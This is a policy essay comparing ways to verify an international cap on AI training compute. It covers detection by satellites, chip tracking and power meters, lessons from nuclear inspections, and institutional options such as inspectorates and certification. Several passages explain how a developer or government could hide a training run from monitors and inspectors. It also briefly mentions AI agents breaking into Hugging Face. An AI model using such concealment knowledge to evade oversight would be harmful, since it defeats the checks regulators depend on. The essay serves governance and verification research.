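Suppose governments have capped training runs at 10^26 operations, and every member has written the cap into law. A developer then trains a model with five times that number and tells nobody. It uses 100,000 chips, each of which delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second once idle time is taken off. The run takes

5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

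The concealed run passes the cap on day 29. An authority has four weeks to prevent the breach and less than five months to stop the developer from finishing the model.

Financial reviews are much slower. The Basel Committee takes 12 to 14 months to review a country's rules, so if a review started on the same day as the run, the model would be seven to nine months old when the report came out. American law generally requires a full on-site examination of a bank every 12 months, or every 18 for small, healthy ones. If examiners visited an AI developer once a year, on a date unrelated to the run, they would have about a 40% chance of arriving during the run, including an 8% chance of arriving before it passed the cap. Year-round examiners, like those at the largest banks, would be closer to what is needed to enforce this cap.

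### What an outsider could notice

A data centre of this size is hard to hide. Figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) imply that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type, draw about 100 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. Removing the heat they produce takes large cooling equipment, which satellites can see. In one open study the paper cites, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

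A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 MW, which puts it at that boundary. The run described here would take almost four years at such a site, but passing the cap would take only 289 days. A stricter cap would make smaller sites worth hiding. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a ceiling on training compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 10^24, a developer could exceed the cap in the same 289 days with 100 chips, which fit in a shipping container.

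Sales records are another way to look for the concealed run's chips. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as the concealed run needs. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, does most of the advanced packaging and only three companies make the memory, but tracking chips from the factory does not find those already sold.

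Electricity records can help regulators find a suspicious site, because AI data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and smelters. Even at a known AI data centre, regulators cannot tell from a power bill whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. This second problem is probably the bigger one, because a developer that already owns 100,000 chips can lie about how it is using them.

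Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, separate the two problems. An outside checker has to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips are what the developer says they are, and that there are no undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent ways of doing this:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips run;
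- taps on the cables between chips, which would show whether the traffic fits the declared work;
- sensors that measure power use, combined with checks on the declared work;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The sensors would help inspectors check whether the declared jobs account for all the computation the chips performed. Over 30 days, the 100,000 chips can perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. If the developer declares jobs that add up to 3 × 10^25, but the power meters show that the chips were busy all month, about 7 × 10^25 operations are unaccounted for. The inspectors would also repeat a random sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, in case the developer had invented some of them to fill the gap.

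In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use. Researchers could start a shared database of public information, such as chip shipments and company announcements, without anyone's permission. She rated a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre much less feasible, because it needs a central body that can demand one. A national authority with the power to demand records could collect the same inventory, but other countries would have to trust that authority's inventory.

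### What nobody has built yet

Baker and colleagues think only three of the six methods, the ones that rely on people, could be used with little preparation, and they are unsure how well those would work. The success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. The chip features, cable taps and sensors can probably be circumvented until engineers have done much more work. That work includes developing tamper-proof enclosures for servers, small computing clusters that rival governments both trust, and a way to recognise code written to fool a check that reruns the declared work.

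In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly judged that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. In one of their designs, equipment in the data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for the data that passes through it. The code does not reveal the data, but it prevents the developer from swapping in different data later. The developer then takes the data to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes and test whether the run obeyed the rules, without either government seeing the other's secrets.

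They thought engineers might develop and install verification equipment outside the chips within months, whereas new chip features would take years to spread. But the neutral data centre doesn't exist yet, and the network equipment still needs research.

There has been some progress since. In April 2026, *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) described a demonstration by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. The participants could inspect each other's code and run it on private data without revealing the data. They used "confidential computing", a security feature of recent Nvidia chips. Harack thinks this is good enough for checking commercial models, but warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. An agreement between those two governments would have to withstand such attempts.

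### Three ways to hide the run

Both designs compared below have more power than any AI body has today. In the network, every national institute can demand records from developers and data-centre operators, and officials from other members review its work once a year. The inspectorate visits every declared large data centre once a month and can demand entry to other sites at short notice.

| Who hides the run | What the home institute sees | What its peers see | What an inspectorate sees |
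|---|---|---|---|
| A company, from an honest institute | A suspicious customer within weeks if the chips are rented, otherwise perhaps nothing until an inspection or a tip | Whatever the institute tells them | Unexplained computing at a monthly visit, if its tools work |
| A government that silences its institute | The run, within weeks | Probably nothing before the run ends, and perhaps nothing afterwards | Unexplained computing at a monthly visit, or a refusal to let inspectors in |
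| A government that runs the project itself | Perhaps nothing | Nothing through the network | Nothing at declared sites, unless chips go missing from one |

When a dishonest company conceals the training run, the network does nearly as well as the inspectorate. If the company rents its chips, the data-centre operator has to report a customer that large, and the institute can ask what the chips are for. If the company owns the data centre, no second business holds separate records, so the institute would need its own meters, regular inspections or an employee willing to talk. International inspectors would need the same things, but they would provide a second chance to notice the run, which is useful if the institute is short of staff.

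With their present powers, CAISI and the British institute might not learn of the run until the company announced the model, and might never learn of it if the company kept the model for internal use.

Suppose the institute's staff discover the run in its fourth week, and a minister orders them to say nothing because the developer is ahead of its foreign rivals. The other members receive the usual signed statement that all developers have complied. Reviewers who arrive months later might find a gap in the files, but the same government decides which files they see. A staff member could warn another country's institute, though in many countries that would be a crime.

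An inspectorate helps most here, because its evidence does not pass through the institute. The government could still turn the inspectors away, but other countries would then know within days that something was wrong, even if they did not know what.

A government could put the chips for a concealed training run on a military base and never mention them to its AI institute. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish methods that need the suspected country's approval from those that need little or no access. Only the second kind would be much use at first, which means satellites, intelligence and chip sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule it out.

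An inspectorate would depend on a tip to find a concealed training run, most likely from another country's intelligence service. It could then ask to visit the site and report to all members what it found, or report that the government had refused the visit. A network has no comparable procedure. Its members could accuse the government themselves, but a rival's accusation is easy to dismiss.

### The nuclear inspectors' record

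All this assumes that inspectors usually find what they look for. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a good record of checking what governments declare, but a much weaker record of finding what governments leave out.

Before 1991, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), the declared facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the agency had no hard information. Inspectors uncovered the weapons programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to give them unrestricted access.

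Iraq had also started a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. An IAEA report called this plan a "blatant and readily detectable violation", and found that wartime bombing had stopped Iraq before it diverted any of the fuel. Inspections would probably have exposed the diversion, but they did not deter Iraq from planning it. Because visits were six months apart, the agency might have noticed too late.

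The inspectors did better in North Korea. In 1992 they began checking the country's first declaration of its nuclear material, and their samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. They found this mismatch without having to be led to a secret site. An AI inspector with reliable power meters could catch a false declaration in a similar way.

In 1974, Iran accepted inspections of all its nuclear material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). But an exiled opposition group publicly exposed the undeclared sites at Natanz and Arak in August 2002. Iran replied that it did not have to declare the Natanz plant until shortly before nuclear material arrived there. An AI agreement could close that gap by requiring notice when construction of a large data centre begins.

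Inspectors have had very little access in Iran since June 2025. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, and Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined the attacks, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran agreed in September to let inspections resume under a set procedure but cancelled the deal ten weeks later, according to an IAEA report whose text was published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Inspectors did return to many undamaged facilities that autumn, as the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told its board (IAEA (2025)).

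A new war began in February 2026. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum promising IAEA supervision, but within days their governments publicly disagreed about whether it covered the bombed sites (KBC, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites*). As of November, the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, and its board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

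Iran is an extreme case, since inspected sites are rarely bombed, but it shows that a legal right of entry achieves little while a government refuses to honour it. Earlier inspections were still useful. The agency knows that about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are unaccounted for because it tracked the stockpile before the attacks. A network that relied on Iran's own reports could not have verified that figure.

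An AI inspectorate with monthly visits would need a staff roughly the size of the IAEA's. The agency's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities last year, or about ten days at each, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. That estimate was probably too low, and companies have built many more since. But many of these data centres do no AI training, and inspectors could take those off the list after a first check.

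### How late is too late

A bank can often recover from a problem that its supervisor discovers late. A bank with too little capital can sell shares, keep its profits or shrink. Late discovery can be expensive, as it was with Silicon Valley Bank, but governments know how to close a failed bank and protect its depositors.

There may be no such second chance with a trained model, because nobody can recall leaked weights. The developer might also have used the model to build a better one before anyone noticed. Harack says that much more capable systems could lead to a permanent loss of human control or give whoever has them a lasting military advantage, but that nobody knows how likely either outcome is.

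Nuclear inspectors base their deadlines on how quickly material could be made into a weapon. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the theft of enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb within about a month, because that material is already close to usable. By the same reasoning, an AI authority would have 29 days to detect a concealed training run if it aims to prevent a breach of the cap, and 145 days if it aims to stop the model from being finished.

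Monthly visits meet both deadlines only if inspectors recognise the run when they see it. Suppose they have a 50% chance of doing so on each visit. They would usually get one visit before the run passed the cap, so about half the time they would not detect it by then. Over the whole run they would get four or five visits, and the chance of missing it every time would fall to between 3% and 6%. That range assumes the visits are independent, but a developer whose concealment worked once could fool the inspectors every month.

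The main reply is that many AI harms are gradual and correctable. Fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs build up over months or years, and governments can respond as they learn more. Most people use the leading models through the developer's own computers, so the developer can change or withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not cause large-scale permanent damage, and OpenAI contained them after it found out. A new model also usually needs more training and testing before it is much use, which gives the authorities some extra time.

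This is a fair description of most harms so far, and it is a good reason not to build an inspectorate for every AI rule. If a cap is meant to slow the general pace of development, a government that discovers a breach six months late can still ban the developer from training for a year. The reply is much less convincing if governments adopted the cap because they feared a model that nobody could recall, since they would then be relying on the danger being smaller than they thought when they signed.

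Slow reviews could still help if they covered the preparations for a run. Finding a site, connecting the power and buying 100,000 chips usually takes longer than the 145 days of training, so a yearly review might reveal a new data centre that the national authority had not recorded. It would not help with a developer that already had the chips for ordinary business and only needed to switch them to the concealed run.

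## Choosing between a network, an inspectorate and a mix

A network would probably miss a training run that a government had decided to hide. An inspectorate might catch it, but only if governments agreed to create one and let the inspectors in. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new international AI bodies, and governments have made more proposals since. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Türkiye wanted a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention and the United Kingdom a set of global principles, according to the newsletter Regroup Playbook. For verification, the important difference between these proposals is who may enter a data centre and with whose permission.

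### The case for a network

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for a network in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They call attempts to centralise AI governance "premature and ill-suited" to such a complex and fast-moving technology. They prefer a structure like the internet's, where data can take another route if one fails. Several bodies working on the same problem will duplicate some effort, but governments can see which approach works, and if one body fails, the others can continue.

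The argument that institutes in a network can back each other up is persuasive for testing methods. If two institutes test a model differently and one misses a dangerous ability, the other may find it. But they can't back each other up if they all fail at once. The foreign institutes all depend on American developers for access, so a single decision in Washington could shut them all out.

Kerry and colleagues accept that rivals will cooperate less than allies. They expect agreements to start with a core group and spread outwards, and think any agreement on military AI has to start with the United States and China. An inspectorate would also need those two governments to agree first, but regulators can do some work through a network until then.

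Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, wanted world leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for AI, Verdict reported. Suneet Muru, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, thought this approach might not suit AI, because financial regulators mainly protect an existing system from shocks. Luke Budka, AI director at the company Definition, objected that hundreds of thousands of language models already ran on personal computers, where no regulator could reach them. His objection matters less for a cap on the largest training runs, which need data centres, but it would apply to any frontier model whose weights had leaked. Wilson Chan, an executive at Permutable AI, cited finance in the same article as a reason to create a "centralised authority" for AI.

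In a 2023 essay for Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the FSB. National regulators and standard-setting bodies would use it to contain AI crises before they spread across borders. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted a scientific panel to advise governments on the facts. To prevent an arms race between the United States and China, they looked to the monitoring and verification methods of arms control, and did not expect the board to check whether rivals kept to limits.

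The British government hopes to make progress through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on frontier AI, and said this would be the main focus of its presidency, according to LBC. The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China are members, but Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". Even if members agreed on principles that legislatures could work from, no one would have the right to verify that developers followed them.

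### The case for inspectors

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders made the best-known proposal for an inspectorate. They wanted an authority like the IAEA that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict how widely developers release their models. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, also supported such a body.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, revived the comparison with the IAEA on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which they signed with others, is much more cautious. The signatories asked UN members to "explore" creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds. The text does not mention inspectors, and an institution could "enable" verification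 just by writing methods for national authorities to use.

The comparison with the IAEA came from interviews with the two leaders. A News reported that Støre had likened the proposed institution to the agency. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer something similar within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody rejected the idea merely because the UN was involved (Enikos' *AI*). Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take it up, since both are more focused than the UN.

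The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and more than 30 countries later backed the call. Five of the institute network's ten members were represented at the launch: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the Commission. The United States, China and the United Kingdom were absent. The call may build support for an institution, but it does not yet show that any country with a leading developer would accept inspections.

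In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a still narrower proposal. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body they want would set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Press accounts of the letter mention no power to inspect or punish developers, so the body as described would be closer to the Basel Committee with an incident database than to the IAEA.

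In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, went further and called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines" for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The signatories included senior Chinese scientists and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They did not specify what the red lines should be (Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*), and governments have not agreed on any.

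Critics of an inspectorate argue that AI is not enough like nuclear material. Regroup Playbook, for example, argues that nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible for AI because anyone can copy and modify software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, answers that inspectors should look at the chips instead. Many of the steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Inspecting chips suits a cap on training compute but is poorly suited to a capability threshold, because a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Belfield acknowledges that his case would weaken if developers found much more efficient methods or could spread training across many small sites.

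The United States and China accept routine international inspections of private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. This is a counterexample to another common objection, that the leading powers would never let foreign inspectors into their companies. But American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and no country has ever used its right under the treaty to demand a surprise inspection of another. The precedent therefore makes routine visits to declared data centres more plausible, but gives little reason to expect inspections of undeclared ones.

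### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed something between a network and an inspectorate. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body certifies a country's system for overseeing AI, not the companies in it. They called the body the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would work as follows:

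1. The IAIO writes minimum standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country puts the standards into law. In the version the proposal sketches, developers need a licence to train or release a model above a set amount of compute, for example 10^24 operations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips need one too. They may not serve unlicensed developers, and they must report customers who train frontier models.
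3. The IAIO checks whether the country has adopted the standards and is able to enforce them. It would probably judge results as well as laws, as the FATF does.
4. If the country passes, the IAIO certifies it.
5. Certified countries ban imports of AI products from uncertified countries, and of other goods that companies made with AI from those countries. They can also stop selling them chips and models.
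6. In the strongest version, a country keeps its own certificate only if it has written these trade bans into its law.

Punishing another country also hurts the country that does it, so each government would rather leave it to the others. The last step is meant to solve this familiar problem. If the bans are already law everywhere, they apply automatically, and a government that wants to spare a trading partner has to risk its own certificate.

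If a carmaker designed its brakes with a model from an uncertified country, certified countries would refuse the cars as well as the model. The carmaker would look for another model supplier, and the model's developer would press its government to seek a certificate. But a customs officer cannot tell from a brake which model helped to design it, so the ban would depend on companies' own records. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods.

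The design comes from existing regimes in which national authorities enforce an international body's findings. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well countries oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if it finds the oversight inadequate, and China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits countries, and ports can detain or turn away ships from those that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force's lists work in a similar way.

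A mix would appeal to the United States and China mainly because their own regulators would keep dealing with their developers. Trager and colleagues thought inspectors at the most advanced companies would probably learn secrets, such as training methods, that could then spread. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but its own authorities would impose any penalties. The IAIO would enter a company only at the government's invitation.

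Certification can also come with help. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and other countries donated courses. An AI institute with a dozen staff would benefit from similar help.

### What a certificate would miss

Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that improvement. Trager and colleagues also report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. However, the FATF's low scores for effectiveness suggest that many of those countries improved their laws more than their enforcement.

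Aviation also shows what can go wrong when countries rely on one another's regulators. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on the FAA's approval. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did. An audit of the American oversight system could easily have missed a fault in one aircraft. The IAIO could likewise certify a country whose government was hiding a training run, because most of its evidence would come from that government.

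Trager and colleagues' proposal covers civilian AI and isn't meant to catch secret state projects. It leaves military and intelligence systems to separate agreements, which they expect to take longer. They suggest that the IAIO could record who owns AI chips and where the chips are, which might reveal that some were missing. Governments could also run their own checks on other countries' oversight, as the FAA does alongside ICAO. These additions would help, but a limit that leaves out government projects gives a rival little reassurance.

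The trade sanction would be as weak against the United States as a blacklist, and other countries would also have to give up everything companies had made with American models. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key country left, others might follow, and the strong version could collapse into a weaker one. To keep the leading countries in, they suggest reserving board seats for them, as the IAEA does for countries with the most advanced nuclear technology.

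Trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, as long as they are not disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues argue that an agreed international standard would make it easier to show that a restriction qualifies. A WTO panel might still ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked.

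The standards would also be difficult to keep up to date. If a developer finds a way to get the same performance from a tenth of the computation, a model trained with 10^25 operations will match one that used to need 10^26, and a cap at 10^26 will no longer limit capabilities as intended. The developer will want to keep its method secret, especially from the IAIO. Trager and colleagues think regulators could estimate the gain from the compute used and the model's test scores, without learning the method. Regulators would still need honest figures for both.

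### Starting with the institutes and adding powers later

Governments could also start with what exists and strengthen it. Belfield's plan has five phases, starting with national institutes testing frontier models. The institutes then develop their network, and governments agree on safeguards at AI summits. An International AI Agency later begins to monitor whether countries apply the safeguards, and finally tries out audits and inspections of data centres. To support this plan, a separate agreement would bar countries without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips and give each chip an identity number that auditors could trace.

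The institutes have done a good deal of the early work. Moving from shared methods to monitoring compliance is the difficult part, and since Belfield wrote, the network has moved towards measurement science instead. Belfield warns that building the institutions could take years or decades. Europe's bank supervisors made a comparable move, but only when they already had a treaty and a crisis gave weaker countries something to gain.

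Regroup Playbook argues for an "ICAO for AI", which would separate technical safety from commercial rivalry. At the 1944 Chicago conference that led to ICAO, the Americans wanted open skies for their airlines, while the British wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The two sides never really settled this, and countries made bilateral deals on routes instead. But the delegates did agree on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

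Sharing AI testing methods and incident reports is like sharing weather reports in aviation, while a cap on training compute is more like the dispute over air routes. The history of aviation is therefore a good argument for technical cooperation on AI, but it gives little reason to expect that such cooperation would lead to a cap.

Under the same model, aviation investigators look for causes rather than someone to hold liable, and airlines and pilots can report honest mistakes without fear that the report will be used against them in court. Regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. AI developers might report near misses sooner under such a rule, but it would not help uncover a deliberate breach of a limit, which the developer has every reason not to report.

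Speed is another claimed advantage. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the IAIO's structure within six months of a summit, and pointed out that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month. But ICAO, the organisation the convention created, did not formally exist until April 1947, when enough countries had ratified it. They also suggested that a smaller group could start first, and that the IAIO could avoid the wait for a treaty by being an independent non-profit.

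Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) draws on case studies of aviation, nuclear energy, finance and scientific bodies, and recommends choosing individual functions instead of a single model. Governments might take common standards from aviation and the management of sudden crises from the FSB. Microsoft has an obvious interest in how strict the result is, and two of the twelve people behind the IAIO proposal worked there. The advice is still sensible, because a limit on frontier AI involves several tasks that need different powers. But a government could adopt all the easy functions, leave out the right of entry, and still call the result a mix.

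### Relying on national law and company promises

The Trump administration rejects most of these plans. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. The administration's AI Action Plan supported cooperation between "likeminded nations", but said that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or had come under the influence of Chinese companies, as Transformer reported. Washington has since agreed to regular AI talks with Beijing, so it seems to object to outside control more than to contact in general.

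Others think the existing rules are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October 2026 that the AI Act could deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. If so, developers need better security, which a national regulator can require without waiting for a treaty.

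The scientists partly agree with him about the cause. Their letter described some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. They concluded that voluntary promises were inadequate because companies had failed to take precautions they already knew about. National law can address that objection if it is strict enough, and it can reach beyond a country's borders through export controls or conditions on access to a large market.

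National law gives other governments no way to check whether a country's developers comply. China cannot verify from American law that an American developer has kept to a limit, and the United States cannot verify it for Chinese developers from Chinese law. A government that believes its rival is cheating will hesitate to restrain its own companies. Several industry leaders have also asked for more than national rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, backed a "global standards body" in 2026, and nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the automation of AI research.

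### The options compared

The table assumes that national authorities have gained the power to demand records.

| | Network | Inspectorate | Jurisdictional certification | National law and company promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent it needs | The national authorities, and legislatures for any new powers | Every country that inspectors would visit, above all the United States and China | Enough large markets to make exclusion painful | Each government for its own law, and the companies for their promises |
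| Time to set up | The network exists, but reviews and new powers would take a few years | Several years; the IAEA took nearly four from Eisenhower's proposal in 1953 to its founding | Six months to agree the structure, on its designers' timetable, and years for laws and audits | Months for promises, often years for laws |
| Right of entry | National authorities only | Its own inspectors, within the terms of the agreement | National authorities, or the IAIO where a government invites it | National authorities only |
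| Dependence on the host state | High, since it supplies the evidence | Lower, though it can still refuse entry | High, although outsiders judge its system | Complete |
| Limits it could verify | Testing and reporting duties; compute caps and capability thresholds if the home authority is honest | Compute caps and containment rules at declared sites, once the tools work; thresholds only with access to models | The same as a network, with a better check on whether authorities enforce the rules | Any limit at home, but without proof for other countries |

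A network is the better choice for rules that each member wants to enforce in its own interest, such as those on incident reporting and basic security. It also suits capability thresholds among close allies, who can share sensitive results and may trust each other's testers. Members must still be able to correct a breach if they discover it late.

An inspectorate makes sense when governments suspect each other of cheating and a single hidden breach could do permanent damage. It needs rules that inspectors can check by measurement, such as compute caps and containment rules. The United States and China would both have to accept visits to their own developers, but few other countries would need to join. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Americans and Soviets stationed inspectors outside each other's factories, including a private company's plant in Utah. The United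 States and China could inspect each other in the same way without founding an agency. An international body would be worth the extra trouble if neither side would believe the other's accusations, or if other countries also wanted proof.

Certification is suited to a different problem, that of developers moving to countries with weak oversight. It works if the largest markets agree on the standard and the countries that might undercut it depend on those markets for trade or chips. If the United States and China agreed to inspect each other, certification could therefore cover everyone else. If either stayed outside, certification could still improve oversight in smaller countries, but it would not verify that the leading developers were complying with a limit.

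National law alone is enough where the harm falls mostly on the country that could have prevented it, or where ordinary security would stop it. It is also the only option for a government that cannot find partners. Such a government can still prepare for a later agreement by requiring developers to keep training records and data-centre operators to register their chips, since inspectors could not reconstruct most of that information years later.
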